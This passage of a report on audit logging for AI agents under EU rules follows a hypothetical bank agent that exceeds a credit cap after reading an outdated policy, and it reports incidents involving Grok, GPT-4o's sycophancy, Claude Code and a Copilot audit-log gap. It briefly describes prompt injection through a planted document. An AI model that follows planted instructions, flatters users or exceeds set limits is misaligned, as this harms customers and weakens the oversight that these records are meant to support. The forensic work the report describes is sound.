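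In the lending case, this definition would help an auditor find the missing instruction by comparing configuration 2.3 with the version the provider originally assessed. It would not help much with the outdated page, because an agent can match its approved version exactly, stay within its intended purpose and still read the wrong document.

The draft does contain requirements on log content that the Commission's request lacked. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, includes clauses on events that may indicate hazardous situations or substantial modifications, on events for monitoring by providers and deployers, and a summary table of events to log. But the provider still has to work out which events qualify by assessing the system's risks. Two definitions in the draft affect the outcome for a bank:

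- An event includes an expected change that does not occur. A missing human approval could therefore be an event, although an agent running under configuration 2.3 would have had no instruction that made it expect one.
- Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The bank's own loss on an oversized loan would not count. The customer's debts might, since the draft recognises economic interference with rights.

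The draft could also narrow the retention gap. Where harm is irreversible, CEN would require providers to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical side of logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. The version in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* covers much of what happens in an agent run. Its possible sources of log information include exchanges between a system and its components, handoffs between AI systems, and the "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data", which would cover the search for the policy page. All of these are optional, and the provider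 decides what to log according to risk. It must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation.

The information the international draft does require is better suited to conventional faults. VDE lists error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps and component identifiers. Nothing malfunctioned in the lending case, so most of the error fields would have been empty.

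Neither logging standard is final. CEN plans to publish the European one on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts. Mahale had found no standard under the Act with a reference in the Official Journal, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records one that took effect on 14 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and does not supply the missing rules on logs. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process of developing such standards more open. For credit assessment, that process will largely determine what the logs contain.

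Mahale searched the Act's original provisions on documentation and logging for "agent", "agentic" and "orchestration" and found none of them. The European Parliament and Council have since added "Agentic AI" to a new Annex XIV, but only as an example in a list of technology codes. These codes specify which systems a certification body is competent to assess and do not affect what an agent's log must contain.

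### Data-protection limits on storing full contexts

Storing the full text of every context would give investigators the most information, but in the lending case that text includes the customer's application and credit score. It may also include personal details that a search returned but the agent never needed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data its purpose requires, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. The amended Article 2(7) of the AI Act confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

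The GDPR allows such records. A bank can keep personal data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, even if the customer asks the bank to delete it. The bank has to decide in advance what each item is for, who may read it and when to delete it. A possible future use is a poor reason for keeping every customer's full file for ten years.

Each context includes the text of the earlier ones, so a log that saves every context in full copies the customer's application repeatedly. Storing each item once, with a list of the items that made up each context, would keep the same evidence with fewer copies to protect and delete.

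CEN's international draft mentions de-identification, the removal of details that link a record to a person. If the bank removes the customer's income and score, an engineer investigating the step can no longer rerun it on the same text. But the policy page and configuration 2.3, the two items most likely to explain the limit, contain no customer data, so the bank could keep both in full for as long as it liked. It could keep the rest for shorter periods and restrict access to it more tightly.

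Data-protection law also gives the bank a reason to keep records. Under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions that significantly affect them and that software makes without human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case from February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may help. A bank would struggle to give that explanation about its agent without records of the run. The right applies regardless of when the AI Act's obligations take effect. Whether it covers the lending case is debatable, because a clerk started the task and the customer received more credit.

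### Rules on finance and on agents elsewhere

Some older financial rules require more detail about individual transactions than the AI Act does. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565 requires EU investment firms to keep records from which a regulator can reconstruct each key stage in processing each transaction, and see any corrections along with the original entries. The firms must keep their records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. These requirements don't apply to the bank's lending, because an ordinary consumer loan is not an investment service. If they did, the search, the call to the scoring agent and the change of limit would probably all count as key stages.

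The rules for consumer loans are in Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026. A lender must reassess the customer's creditworthiness before any significant increase in credit, and must document both its assessment procedures and the information it relied on. The documentation duty covers the score of 710 and probably the lending policy in force, whether a clerk or an agent does the work.

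Outside the EU, some governments have begun to address AI agents explicitly, though not yet with binding record-keeping duties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to give agents identities that can be traced to an accountable person or organisation, and to set checkpoints at which a human must approve high-stakes actions. The bank removed a checkpoint of this kind when it moved to configuration 2.3.

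In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and link their actions to whoever authorised them. The project concerns the authority chain, which Article 12 does not mention. NIST's guidance is not law, but regulators and large customers often adopt it.

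### The lending case under these rules

If the bank had complied with every EU duty described here on the day of the increase, including those that do not yet apply, it would have had a log under Article 12, probably with the time, the user and the tool calls. The bank could have justified omitting the policy page's text by arguing that its risk assessment did not identify outdated documents as a hazard. The change to configuration 2.3 would have been more likely to appear in the log, because removing a human check might be a substantial modification. The technical documentation would have described the provider's intended human oversight, so an investigator could have compared that design with the instructions in force.

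The duty to investigate serious incidents would probably not have applied. The Act reserves that term for outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and exceeding the bank's own cap is not in itself one of these. Article 86 would have helped only if the customer had asked for an explanation and considered the larger limit harmful. Even then, the bank could have answered that its agent set the limit after obtaining a score of 710, without finding out that the agent had read an outdated page.

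The consumer credit rules would have been the most useful, although they were not written for agents. With the lending policy and the customer's information on file, the bank could have proved that the agent exceeded the cap. But none of these rules clearly requires the bank to save the page as the agent received it, or to fill in an approval field for every new limit.

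## Recording the configuration in force

Version 2.3 of the bank's configuration omits one sentence that was in version 2.2. The agent's program is the same in both, so a list of software releases would show no change. An investigator needs the text of both versions to find the missing sentence, and evidence of which version the agent was using when it raised the limit.

Many other edits can change what an agent does without changing its program. The table gives one example for each part of the configuration.

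| Part | A change that could alter what the bank's agent does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone deletes the sentence about asking a human, as in version 2.3 |
| Model version | A newer model follows the same sentence less strictly |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | A higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. A lower reasoning effort means that the model generates less text before it acts, so it may not look for a newer policy page |
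| Tool descriptions (the text from which the model learns what each tool does) | The description of the policy search no longer warns that some pages are out of date |
| Permissions | The bank lets the agent's account set limits up to 20,000 euros instead of 10,000, and a call that the database would have refused goes through |
| Safety filters | A filter starts to block certain requests or send them to a different model |
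| Skills (written guidance for a type of task) and memory files | The agent saves a note that a score above 700 justifies a limit of 15,000, and later runs start with that note in their context |
| Surrounding code | New code shortens long contexts and cuts out an instruction |

Only the last row concerns program code in the usual sense. A memory file counts as configuration if the code loads it before the run starts, but any stored memories the agent finds by searching during the run are retrieved content.

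### Manifests and change logs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and the same text always gives the same string. Changing a single comma changes the string, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct a different text that gives the same string as the original.

The bank can use hashes to record its configuration in four steps:

1. Store the exact text or value of each part in an archive, under its hash. An unchanged part is already there, so the archive needs only one copy of it however many versions use it.
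2. List the parts and their hashes in a manifest, always in the same order, and hash the list. If *h<sub>1</sub>* to *h<sub>n</sub>* are the hashes of the parts, the manifest's identifier is *m* = *H*(*h<sub>1</sub>* ∥ … ∥ *h<sub>n</sub>*), where *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins strings end to end.
3. Have the surrounding code write *m* next to every action the agent takes.
4. For every change, log the old and new identifiers, who made the change, when and why, and who approved it, or "none".

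In the lending case, the two manifests might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Part | Version 2.2 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7c1e | **b94a** |
| Model version | 05d2 | 05d2 |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | e3b7 | e3b7 |
| Tool descriptions | 91fa | 91fa |
| Permissions | 4ac8 | 4ac8 |
| Safety filters | d610 | d610 |
| Skills and memory files | 28e5 | 28e5 |
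| Surrounding code | f07b | f07b |
| **Manifest identifier** | **3fd0** | **e862** |

The database line would now read "limit: 5,000 to 15,000, configuration e862". An investigator can use that identifier to look up the manifest, see that only the instructions differ from the previous version, and compare the two stored texts to find the deleted sentence. The change log shows who deleted it twelve days before the run. The hashes don't show how much a change matters, since deleting a comma alters the identifier as thoroughly as deleting a rule.

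*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a simpler record. In its example, an agent diagnoses database failures. When a run starts, the software records the agent's version, the model, the version of the instructions ("rca-prompt-v7.2"), the permissions and the authority chain. These labels are easier to read than hashes, but somebody can edit the instructions without changing the label, by mistake or on purpose. A bank can keep both, using the label for people and the hash as evidence.

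Their stamp also covers a whole run, but an agent's configuration can now change during a run. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers have been able to replace an agent's entire tool list during a session since 30 October 2026. With the GPT-6 Astra model, they can also change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation. An identifier recorded at the start of such a session would be wrong for some of the later actions, so each action needs its own identifier.

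### Model names and aliases

A configuration usually identifies its model by name, but some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a new model at any time. OpenAI pointed the alias chat-latest to a new version four times between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that move automatically to each new stable version. If the bank's agent used an alias, its model could change without anyone at the bank doing anything.

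A model ID doesn't always show whether it is an alias. *Model IDs and versioning*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a single fixed version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and advised developers to use specific versions instead of aliases.

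The manifest should therefore contain a fixed model name. The log of each call should also record which model answered, since it may not be the one the agent requested. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes filters that look for suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and send risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Legitimate security work can also trigger these filters. A manifest listing only GPT-5.3-Codex would be wrong for the rerouted calls, but the responding model's name appears in the request logs, so a deployer can save it.

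A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a name, but it may change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to these components the most likely cause. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept both names and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that read scanned payslips with one of these models could have given different results before and after that day, even with identical manifests.

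Some provider-side faults affect so few runs that a deployer might never notice a pattern. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report on complaints about its coding agent, traces mid-sentence language switches to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Providers have also stopped letting deployers control some settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so a deployer can record only that it did not set one.

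### Instructions that the agent edits itself

OpenClaw keeps much of its configuration in text files that the agent can edit. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. One file describes the agent's personality and safety boundaries, another lists tasks for the agent to check on periodically, and another holds long-term memories that the software inserts into the instructions. The agent also deletes one of its own setup files after using it.

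The same request can change an agent's configuration in one run but not in another. Gruber and Hilgert found that an agent asked for a reminder may either create a scheduled task or edit its file of periodic tasks. Editing that file changes the instructions for later runs, although the user only wanted a reminder.

An investigator can recover part of this history from the disk. OpenClaw makes dated backups of its main settings file, and the latest backup from before an incident gives a rough idea of the settings in force. If the agent used its tools to rewrite a memory file, the session transcript contains the new text, but it does not record changes the user made to the file in a text editor. OpenClaw also does not reliably keep the full tool descriptions or the complete instructions that the model received. Its runtime logs can help show which tools were available, but the software deletes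 log files older than 24 hours.

The bank could avoid most of this reconstruction by including skills and memory files in the manifest. The surrounding code would hash each file when loading it and archive any version not already stored. When the agent edited a file, the change log would record which run made the edit and who approved it, or "none" if nobody did. An unapproved edit may be acceptable in a memory file that holds harmless preferences, but if the file can influence credit limits, the bank would probably want a person to approve the edit before another run could use it.

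Archiving whole files can expose credentials. OpenClaw's main settings file contains the access token for its Telegram connection, so anyone who could read the archive could also take over that connection. The software needs to remove credentials before it hashes and stores the file. An investigator only needs a record of which credential the agent used, without the secret itself.

### The configuration that actually ran

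If the bank computes its manifest from a repository of approved texts, the manifest describes the configuration the bank intended to run, which may differ from the one in force. A server that loads its instructions only at startup may keep using version 2.2 for days after the bank approves 2.3. In a staged release, where a small share of users gets the new version first, both versions run at once on purpose. A provider can also update its side of the system while the bank's texts stay the same.

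The configuration in force can differ from the one the operator intended. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see what effect it had. One of the lines it identified included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

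By then xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions for about two months. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison notes that this line does not appear in the published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever new instructions went live. Anyone who relied on the public history to investigate the July posts would have read instructions that differed from the ones Grok was using.

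The code that calls the model should compute the manifest from what it is about to send. The bank can then compare the result with its list of approved manifests and raise an alert if none matches. At xAI, a check like this could have caught the obsolete instructions on the first request after the update, but only if it ran after the code that inserted them.

### Three configuration changes and the records behind them

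Two months before the July failure, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in its replies. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, made on 14 May 2025 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed the company's review process, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February.

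The precise time suggests that xAI identified the change from a log of edits. Outsiders could not check the company's account, because it began publishing the instructions only after the incident. A log built from approved change requests would have missed this edit, since nobody had approved it. The log therefore has to record every edit, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could connect the problem to the update because it knew the release dates, and could undo it because it still had the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore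 the old model, which took about 24 hours. The date of a conversation during those few days would not always be enough to tell whether a user who selected GPT-4o was talking to the old model, the new one, or the new one with different instructions.

Users had little other information. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had included too little detail about the changes. According to its account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good. An ordinary approval field would omit this warning, but a change log is more useful for assigning responsibility if it includes the warnings the approver had seen.

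Neither of these cases involved much of an agent, but a 2026 case did. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can read and edit a developer's files. After users complained that its work had got worse, the company traced the complaints to three changes, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes:

| Change | In force | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
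| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium, to cut waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug removed it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final response | 16 to 20 April | Together with other changes to the instructions, it reduced the quality of the code |

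Two of the changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, so the complaints looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because its staff were using different builds from its customers (InfoQ, 2026).

Engineers were able to settle the question of the word limits because the text of the instructions had been stored. They removed lines from it and ran a wider set of tests than they had used before the release, and one test showed a 3% drop. The idle-session bug took more than a week to track down, even though the company had the full history of its code. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Both investigations required going back to a particular version, but the version history alone did not identify the cause.

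Customers did not have these internal records, only logs of their own sessions. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

A customer's own change log would not have shown the lower reasoning effort, because most users had left the setting at its default and had no change to record. A manifest should therefore contain the value in force for every setting, including those that nobody at the organisation chose.

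### What a deployer cannot record about a hosted model

If the bank uses a model that runs on the provider's computers, it cannot hash the weights because it never has them. It can save everything it sends and receives, the model names it requested and got back, and the time of each call. It cannot independently record which routing software, filters and sampling code handled a call, or which hardware and serving software ran the model. Some filters also act during a run. OpenAI's misalignment checks on GPT-6 Astra, for example, can stop a conversation for review. The bank could log the interruption, but its manifest would not cover the software that caused it.

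Providers disclose some of this information. OpenAI publishes a dated changelog for its API, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists dated changes to ChatGPT. These lists are worth saving with the bank's own records, although the provider decides what they include and in how much detail.

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its own apps, but its *System prompts* shows that the archive is incomplete. For current models, the archive contains one version of the prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to the published prompts do not apply to the API, so a bank that built its agent on the API would learn little from them about its own configuration.

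Outsiders can still learn a lot from the archive's dated texts. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) turned the archive into a version history and compared the two models' prompts. The newer prompt had a section encouraging the model to attempt a task when only minor details are missing, instead of asking the user first. A similar line in the bank's instructions could make its agent less likely to stop and ask a clerk. The archive leaves out the tool descriptions, so Willison got a list of them by asking the model for an exact copy. That list is weaker evidence than a published text because the model may not reproduce the descriptions accurately.

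Anthropic publishes the prompts of its chat systems, and xAI has a public repository containing prompts for Grok, although Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes such prompts. The July 2025 failure showed that xAI's repository could not be relied on to match what was running.

The bank can make up for some of the missing information by running the same set of invented loan applications through the agent every night and storing the results. If the results shifted suddenly while the bank's manifest stayed the same, the bank would first suspect a change by the provider. Small changes would be hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation, and a test set can miss the kind of task that got worse, as Anthropic's did before the April release. A bank that needs firmer evidence could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and record the hash of the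 weights in the manifest, but it would have to maintain the model and the serving software itself.

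## Recording what the agent retrieved and read

The bank's agent started every application under configuration 2.3 with the same instructions, but the text it read during the run differed from case to case. In the lending case, it read a policy page that the bank had replaced a month earlier. An investigator can establish this reliably only from a record made during the run, because several programs handle a page on its way to the model and each can change what the model receives.

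### How a page reaches the context

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts and adds the results to the context. The sequence below largely follows *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

1. Before any run, software splits the documents into passages and stores them in an index. *VersionRAG* (2025), for example, uses passages of at most 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Many indexes also hold an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that lets software measure how similar two texts are in meaning.
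2. The model generates a query, and software may rewrite it or split it into several.
3. The index returns the passages that best match the query. A sample program in *Agentic Large Language Models* fetches 200 of these candidates.
4. Software ranks the candidates, removes duplicates and keeps the best few, eight in the sample program.
5. The surrounding code adds these passages to the context, with or without their titles and dates, and may cut long ones short.
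6. In a long run, the code may replace older parts of the context with a summary. From then on, the model works from the summary and no longer has the page.

If a policy page gives a cap in one passage and an exception in the next, the cap can reach the model without the exception. A log entry that names only the page would not show that the exception was missing.

The sequence does not check whether a page is still in force unless someone adds that check, and the page's similarity to the question is a poor substitute. When a policy changes a period from 30 days to 60, both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the period, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. A newer document can also rank far lower because it uses different words. In an example from a collection of 2,300 software documents, *Controlling Authority Retrieval*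 (2026) reports that a note announcing a security fix ranked 420th for a question about the flaw, and that the system answered that the flaw was still open.

Marking a text as out of date may not help either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store an agent's long-term memories. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and had an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. One revoked policy, for example, had let a single operator transfer up to a million dollars. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A store may record that a policy is no longer valid, but applications normally pass only the policy's text to the model, so the model doesn't receive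 that record.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), changing the visible date had only a modest effect on models' answers, but the answers changed sharply if the context made clear when the information had stopped being valid. The bank should therefore keep each passage exactly as the model received it, including any date or warning attached to it.

### Why the current page is not enough

The agent had received an older version of the bank's policy page. An investigator who opens the page a week after the run will find the cap of 8,000 and might wrongly conclude that the agent had read it and ignored it.

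Repeating a search does not reliably recover the text the agent read. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) repeated 50 queries on a synthetic collection of 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but embedding search, using a fast approximate index with realistic settings, gave varying results for 80% of the queries. Overlap between two sets of results was measured as the number of documents in both divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 1. Embedding search averaged 0.611, with a worst case of 0.210. Sulpovar's company develops ContextNest, a competing way to select documents, so an independent repeat would be useful.

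A live index also changes over time. If the bank switches to a different embedding model, the old similarity scores become meaningless, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the embedding model's name and version.

The current text can also be the wrong standard for judging the action. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) makes this point about medical negligence cases, where a court may need the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment and could be misled by newer findings. If the bank raised its cap to 20,000 next year, the limit of 15,000 would still have broken the rule in force at the time. The bank's archive therefore needs a start and end date for every version of a policy.

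### The fields to keep

The table shows a record of the outdated page, with invented values and a hash cut to four characters.

| Field | In the lending case | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "maximum credit limit existing customer" | Whether the agent asked for the wrong thing or the search returned the wrong thing |
| Index version | Index 118, with the name and version of its embedding model | Whether the current page was there to find |
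| Item identifier | Lending policy, version 6, passage 3 | Which version of the page the agent received |
| Content hash | 5ae0 | Whether a text from the archive is the one the model received |
| Time of reading | 10:42:07 on the day of the run | Whether the bank had already replaced the page |
| Position in the context | First of eight passages, not shortened, still present when the model chose the limit | Whether the model had the whole passage when it acted |
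| Authority for this decision | None over the amount, because version 7 had replaced the page | Whether the bank's rules allowed the page to determine the limit |

The hash should cover the passage as the code inserted it. A hash of the whole file would not show which part reached the model, or whether the code had shortened it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists similarity scores and the access filter, the rule that limits which documents a search may return. In the lending case, the scores could show how close the current page came to being selected, and the filter could show whether the agent's account was allowed to see it.

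Commercial logs don't necessarily contain all of this. The common audit log fields listed in Microsoft's Copilot documentation can record the identifier, name, location and sensitivity label of each file or email that Copilot accessed, and whether the access succeeded. They don't include a content hash, document version or position in the context. An investigator could learn that Copilot had read a policy file, but would need another source to find out what the file contained at the time.

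### An audit log that left files out

A log with the right fields can still have missing entries. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw that let it use a file's contents in an answer without naming the file in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, security researcher Zack Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which reportedly fixed it on 17 August 2025 but chose not to notify customers. In a one-request test of the fix, described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

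A company that searched its older logs for everyone who had used a confidential file through Copilot could have got an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing. The bank can reduce this risk by having the code that inserts a passage into the context write the log entry in the same step. If the code can't write the entry, it shouldn't insert the passage.

Complete retrieval records also create a legal burden. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that a file Copilot opened only briefly could become relevant to a lawsuit, and that the other side could then demand the file.

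### Available, read or influential

What an agent could have read is easily confused with what entered its context or what influenced its action. Permissions and the contents of the index determine what the agent could have read, which at a bank might be thousands of pages. Vispute and Kadam log only what entered the context, including the identifiers of the retrieved passages and their total length.

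That is a sensible default, but the bank should also be able to reconstruct what the agent could have retrieved. If the index contained the current policy page, the bank would look for a fault in the ranking or the query. If the page was missing, whoever updates the index would have to explain why.

Records of what an agent retrieved and read don't establish that a text influenced its action, and neither does a citation. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined retrieval products from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and describes their citations as attributions that the model generates. None of the four companies offers cryptographic proof of where the texts in a collection came from, and such proof would not show influence either. To test whether a page influenced a step, an engineer has to change the page and run the step again.

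### Which sources may determine which part of an action

Whether the old page influenced the limit is a separate question from whether the bank's rules allowed it to. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, judge a source's authority separately for the tool an agent calls and for each argument, meaning each value the agent passes to the tool. In their example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. An old address in its memory has no bearing on whether to send an email, but the agent could use it instead of the correct one. In the lending case, the clerk's request authorised the agent to process the application, but the policy in force should have capped the amount.

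Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks, writing 250 themselves and adapting the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each task had one correct next action and eight pieces of context, such as the user's request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or an outside note. They examined one tool choice and two arguments per task, for a total of 1,350 choices.

The main experiment added a statement to the context and varied its label while keeping its wording and position the same. The label marked the source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. Across five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct choice and 1.7% of cases where it supported that choice.

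When the label in the competing cases changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. The models gave untrusted statements less weight but were still influenced by them. Their error rate rose from 6.7% before the extra statement to 9.5% after a competing statement labeled untrusted. These models had an explicit rule about which sources could determine an action. Without it, the error rate with the untrusted statement was 14.9%.

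A second experiment removed one piece of legitimate evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, this turned the model's correct choice into a wrong one, and also removing the unauthorised competing text made the choice correct again. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. A model answered "two" with the full context, "four" without the current authorisation, and "two" again once the old preference was removed as well. An agent at a bank could set correct limits for months with an outdated page in its context, then make a mistake when a search misses the current page. A retrieval record would let the bank find the outdated page before that happened.

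All these figures come from stress tests of open-weight models well behind the leading systems of late 2026. They don't measure how often deployed agents make such mistakes, because Liao and colleagues deliberately put competing text in the tasks. A written label is also only a substitute for the ways real systems indicate where a text came from. Still, because a label alone can change an action, the bank should log any label the model received with a passage.

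People can also disagree about authority. Three outside annotators judged a sample of the same material, and their consensus matched the original labels in 78.9% of cases. Two reviewers at the bank might fill in the authority field differently unless the bank writes down a rule, such as "only the policy version in force may set the maximum amount".

### When retrieved text contains instructions

Someone may plant instructions in a document to misdirect an agent that reads it, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. The agent still acts with the user's permissions, so an ordinary log attributes the result to the user. Suppose an applicant uploaded a document containing a hidden request for a higher limit, and the bank's agent followed it. The database would record the change as usual, under the clerk's account. A record showing that the request came from the applicant's document would make it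 easier for the bank to clear the clerk.

The retrieval record should therefore include who wrote or last edited each item and how it reached the bank. Sulpovar and colleagues' log format includes the author and the time of the last edit. This information also has to be kept when an item is copied. If the agent summarises an uploaded document in a memory file, a later run may treat the summary as the agent's own note, so the summary needs a reference to the original document.

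Microsoft's audit log can mark a file in which a detector found planted instructions. The mark gives investigators a lead, but an unmarked file may still contain such instructions. Checking who wrote a text is not enough either because, as Shen and colleagues point out, an organisation's own policy still passes every check of its origin after it is revoked. The outdated page in the lending case was the bank's own, so only checking whether it was still valid could have caught it.

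### What survived on an OpenClaw disk

Gruber and Hilgert's study of an early 2026 version of OpenClaw also shows how much an investigator can recover from an agent's ordinary files. The session transcripts were the richest source. They contained the user's messages, the name and arguments of each tool call, and its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. Uploaded files, memory notes, a search index of the agent's memories, and records of scheduled and delegated tasks also remained on the disk.

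The full context that the software assembled for each step did not survive. If the agent opened a file with a tool, the transcript contained the result, but the software also inserted memory and other files into the instructions without a tool call. A list of these files and their lengths sometimes survived, but it could reflect only the latest state. The transcripts also marked where the software had summarised earlier parts of a conversation. From these records, an investigator could estimate what the model had received at a given step but not recover it exactly.

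OpenClaw has since reduced this gap. Its *Trajectory bundles* describes a recorder, on by default, that captures the compiled context, the submitted prompt, and each tool call and result. The recorder keeps only the latest 10 MiB of each session, removes runs older than 14 days, and shortens very long texts. A crash can lose unsaved events, and whoever starts the software can turn the recorder off. A customer may complain months after a decision, so a bank that relied on such a recorder would have to copy its records into longer-term storage within two weeks.

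### Full contexts or references

Storing the full context of every model call would leave much less to reconstruct. To estimate the storage needed, suppose the bank's agent processes 1,000 applications a day, each with the four model calls of the lending case. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 40 KB, the request and application 6 KB, the eight passages 8 KB in total, and the score and the confirmation of the new limit 1 KB each. The four contexts are 46, 54, 55 and 56 KB long, or 211 KB per application.

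If the bank instead stored each item once and kept a list of the items in each context, the passages and instructions would go into a shared archive, since many runs use the same ones. Each run would add 8 KB of its own text (the application, the score and the confirmation) and perhaps 6 KB of log entries with hashes and references. Keeping only the log entries and relying on other systems for the text would use the least storage.

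| Method | Per run | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every context | 211 KB | 77 GB |
| Each item once, with hashes and references | 14 KB | 5.1 GB, plus about 20 MB for an archive of 2,000 policy pages |
| Hashes and references only | 6 KB | 2.2 GB |

Even 77 GB a year is little for a bank to store, but the gap between full contexts and distinct text grows with longer runs. If the first context has length *b* and each later call adds *d*, then *n* full contexts take up *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2, while the distinct text takes up *b* + (*n* − 1)*d*. With *b* = 46 KB, *d* = 5 KB and 100 calls, the full contexts need about 29 MB and the distinct text 541 KB. Vispute and Kadam's preliminary estimate for a ten-step run is about 560 KB for cumulative snapshots and 25 to 130 KB for their own, more selective record.

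A log that stores each item once must also record the order of the items and any cuts to provide the same evidence as a log of full contexts. Keeping only hashes and references would save the bank another 3 GB a year, but the bank could lose the evidence. A hash can confirm that a text is the one the model received, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the bank had deleted the old policy page, an investigator would have no text to check against the hash.

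Sulpovar and colleagues found that their own design had the same weakness with live data, such as a list of open support tickets. The basic log kept only a hash of the result, which is of little use once the list has changed. They added a store that can hold the result itself, for 30 days by default.

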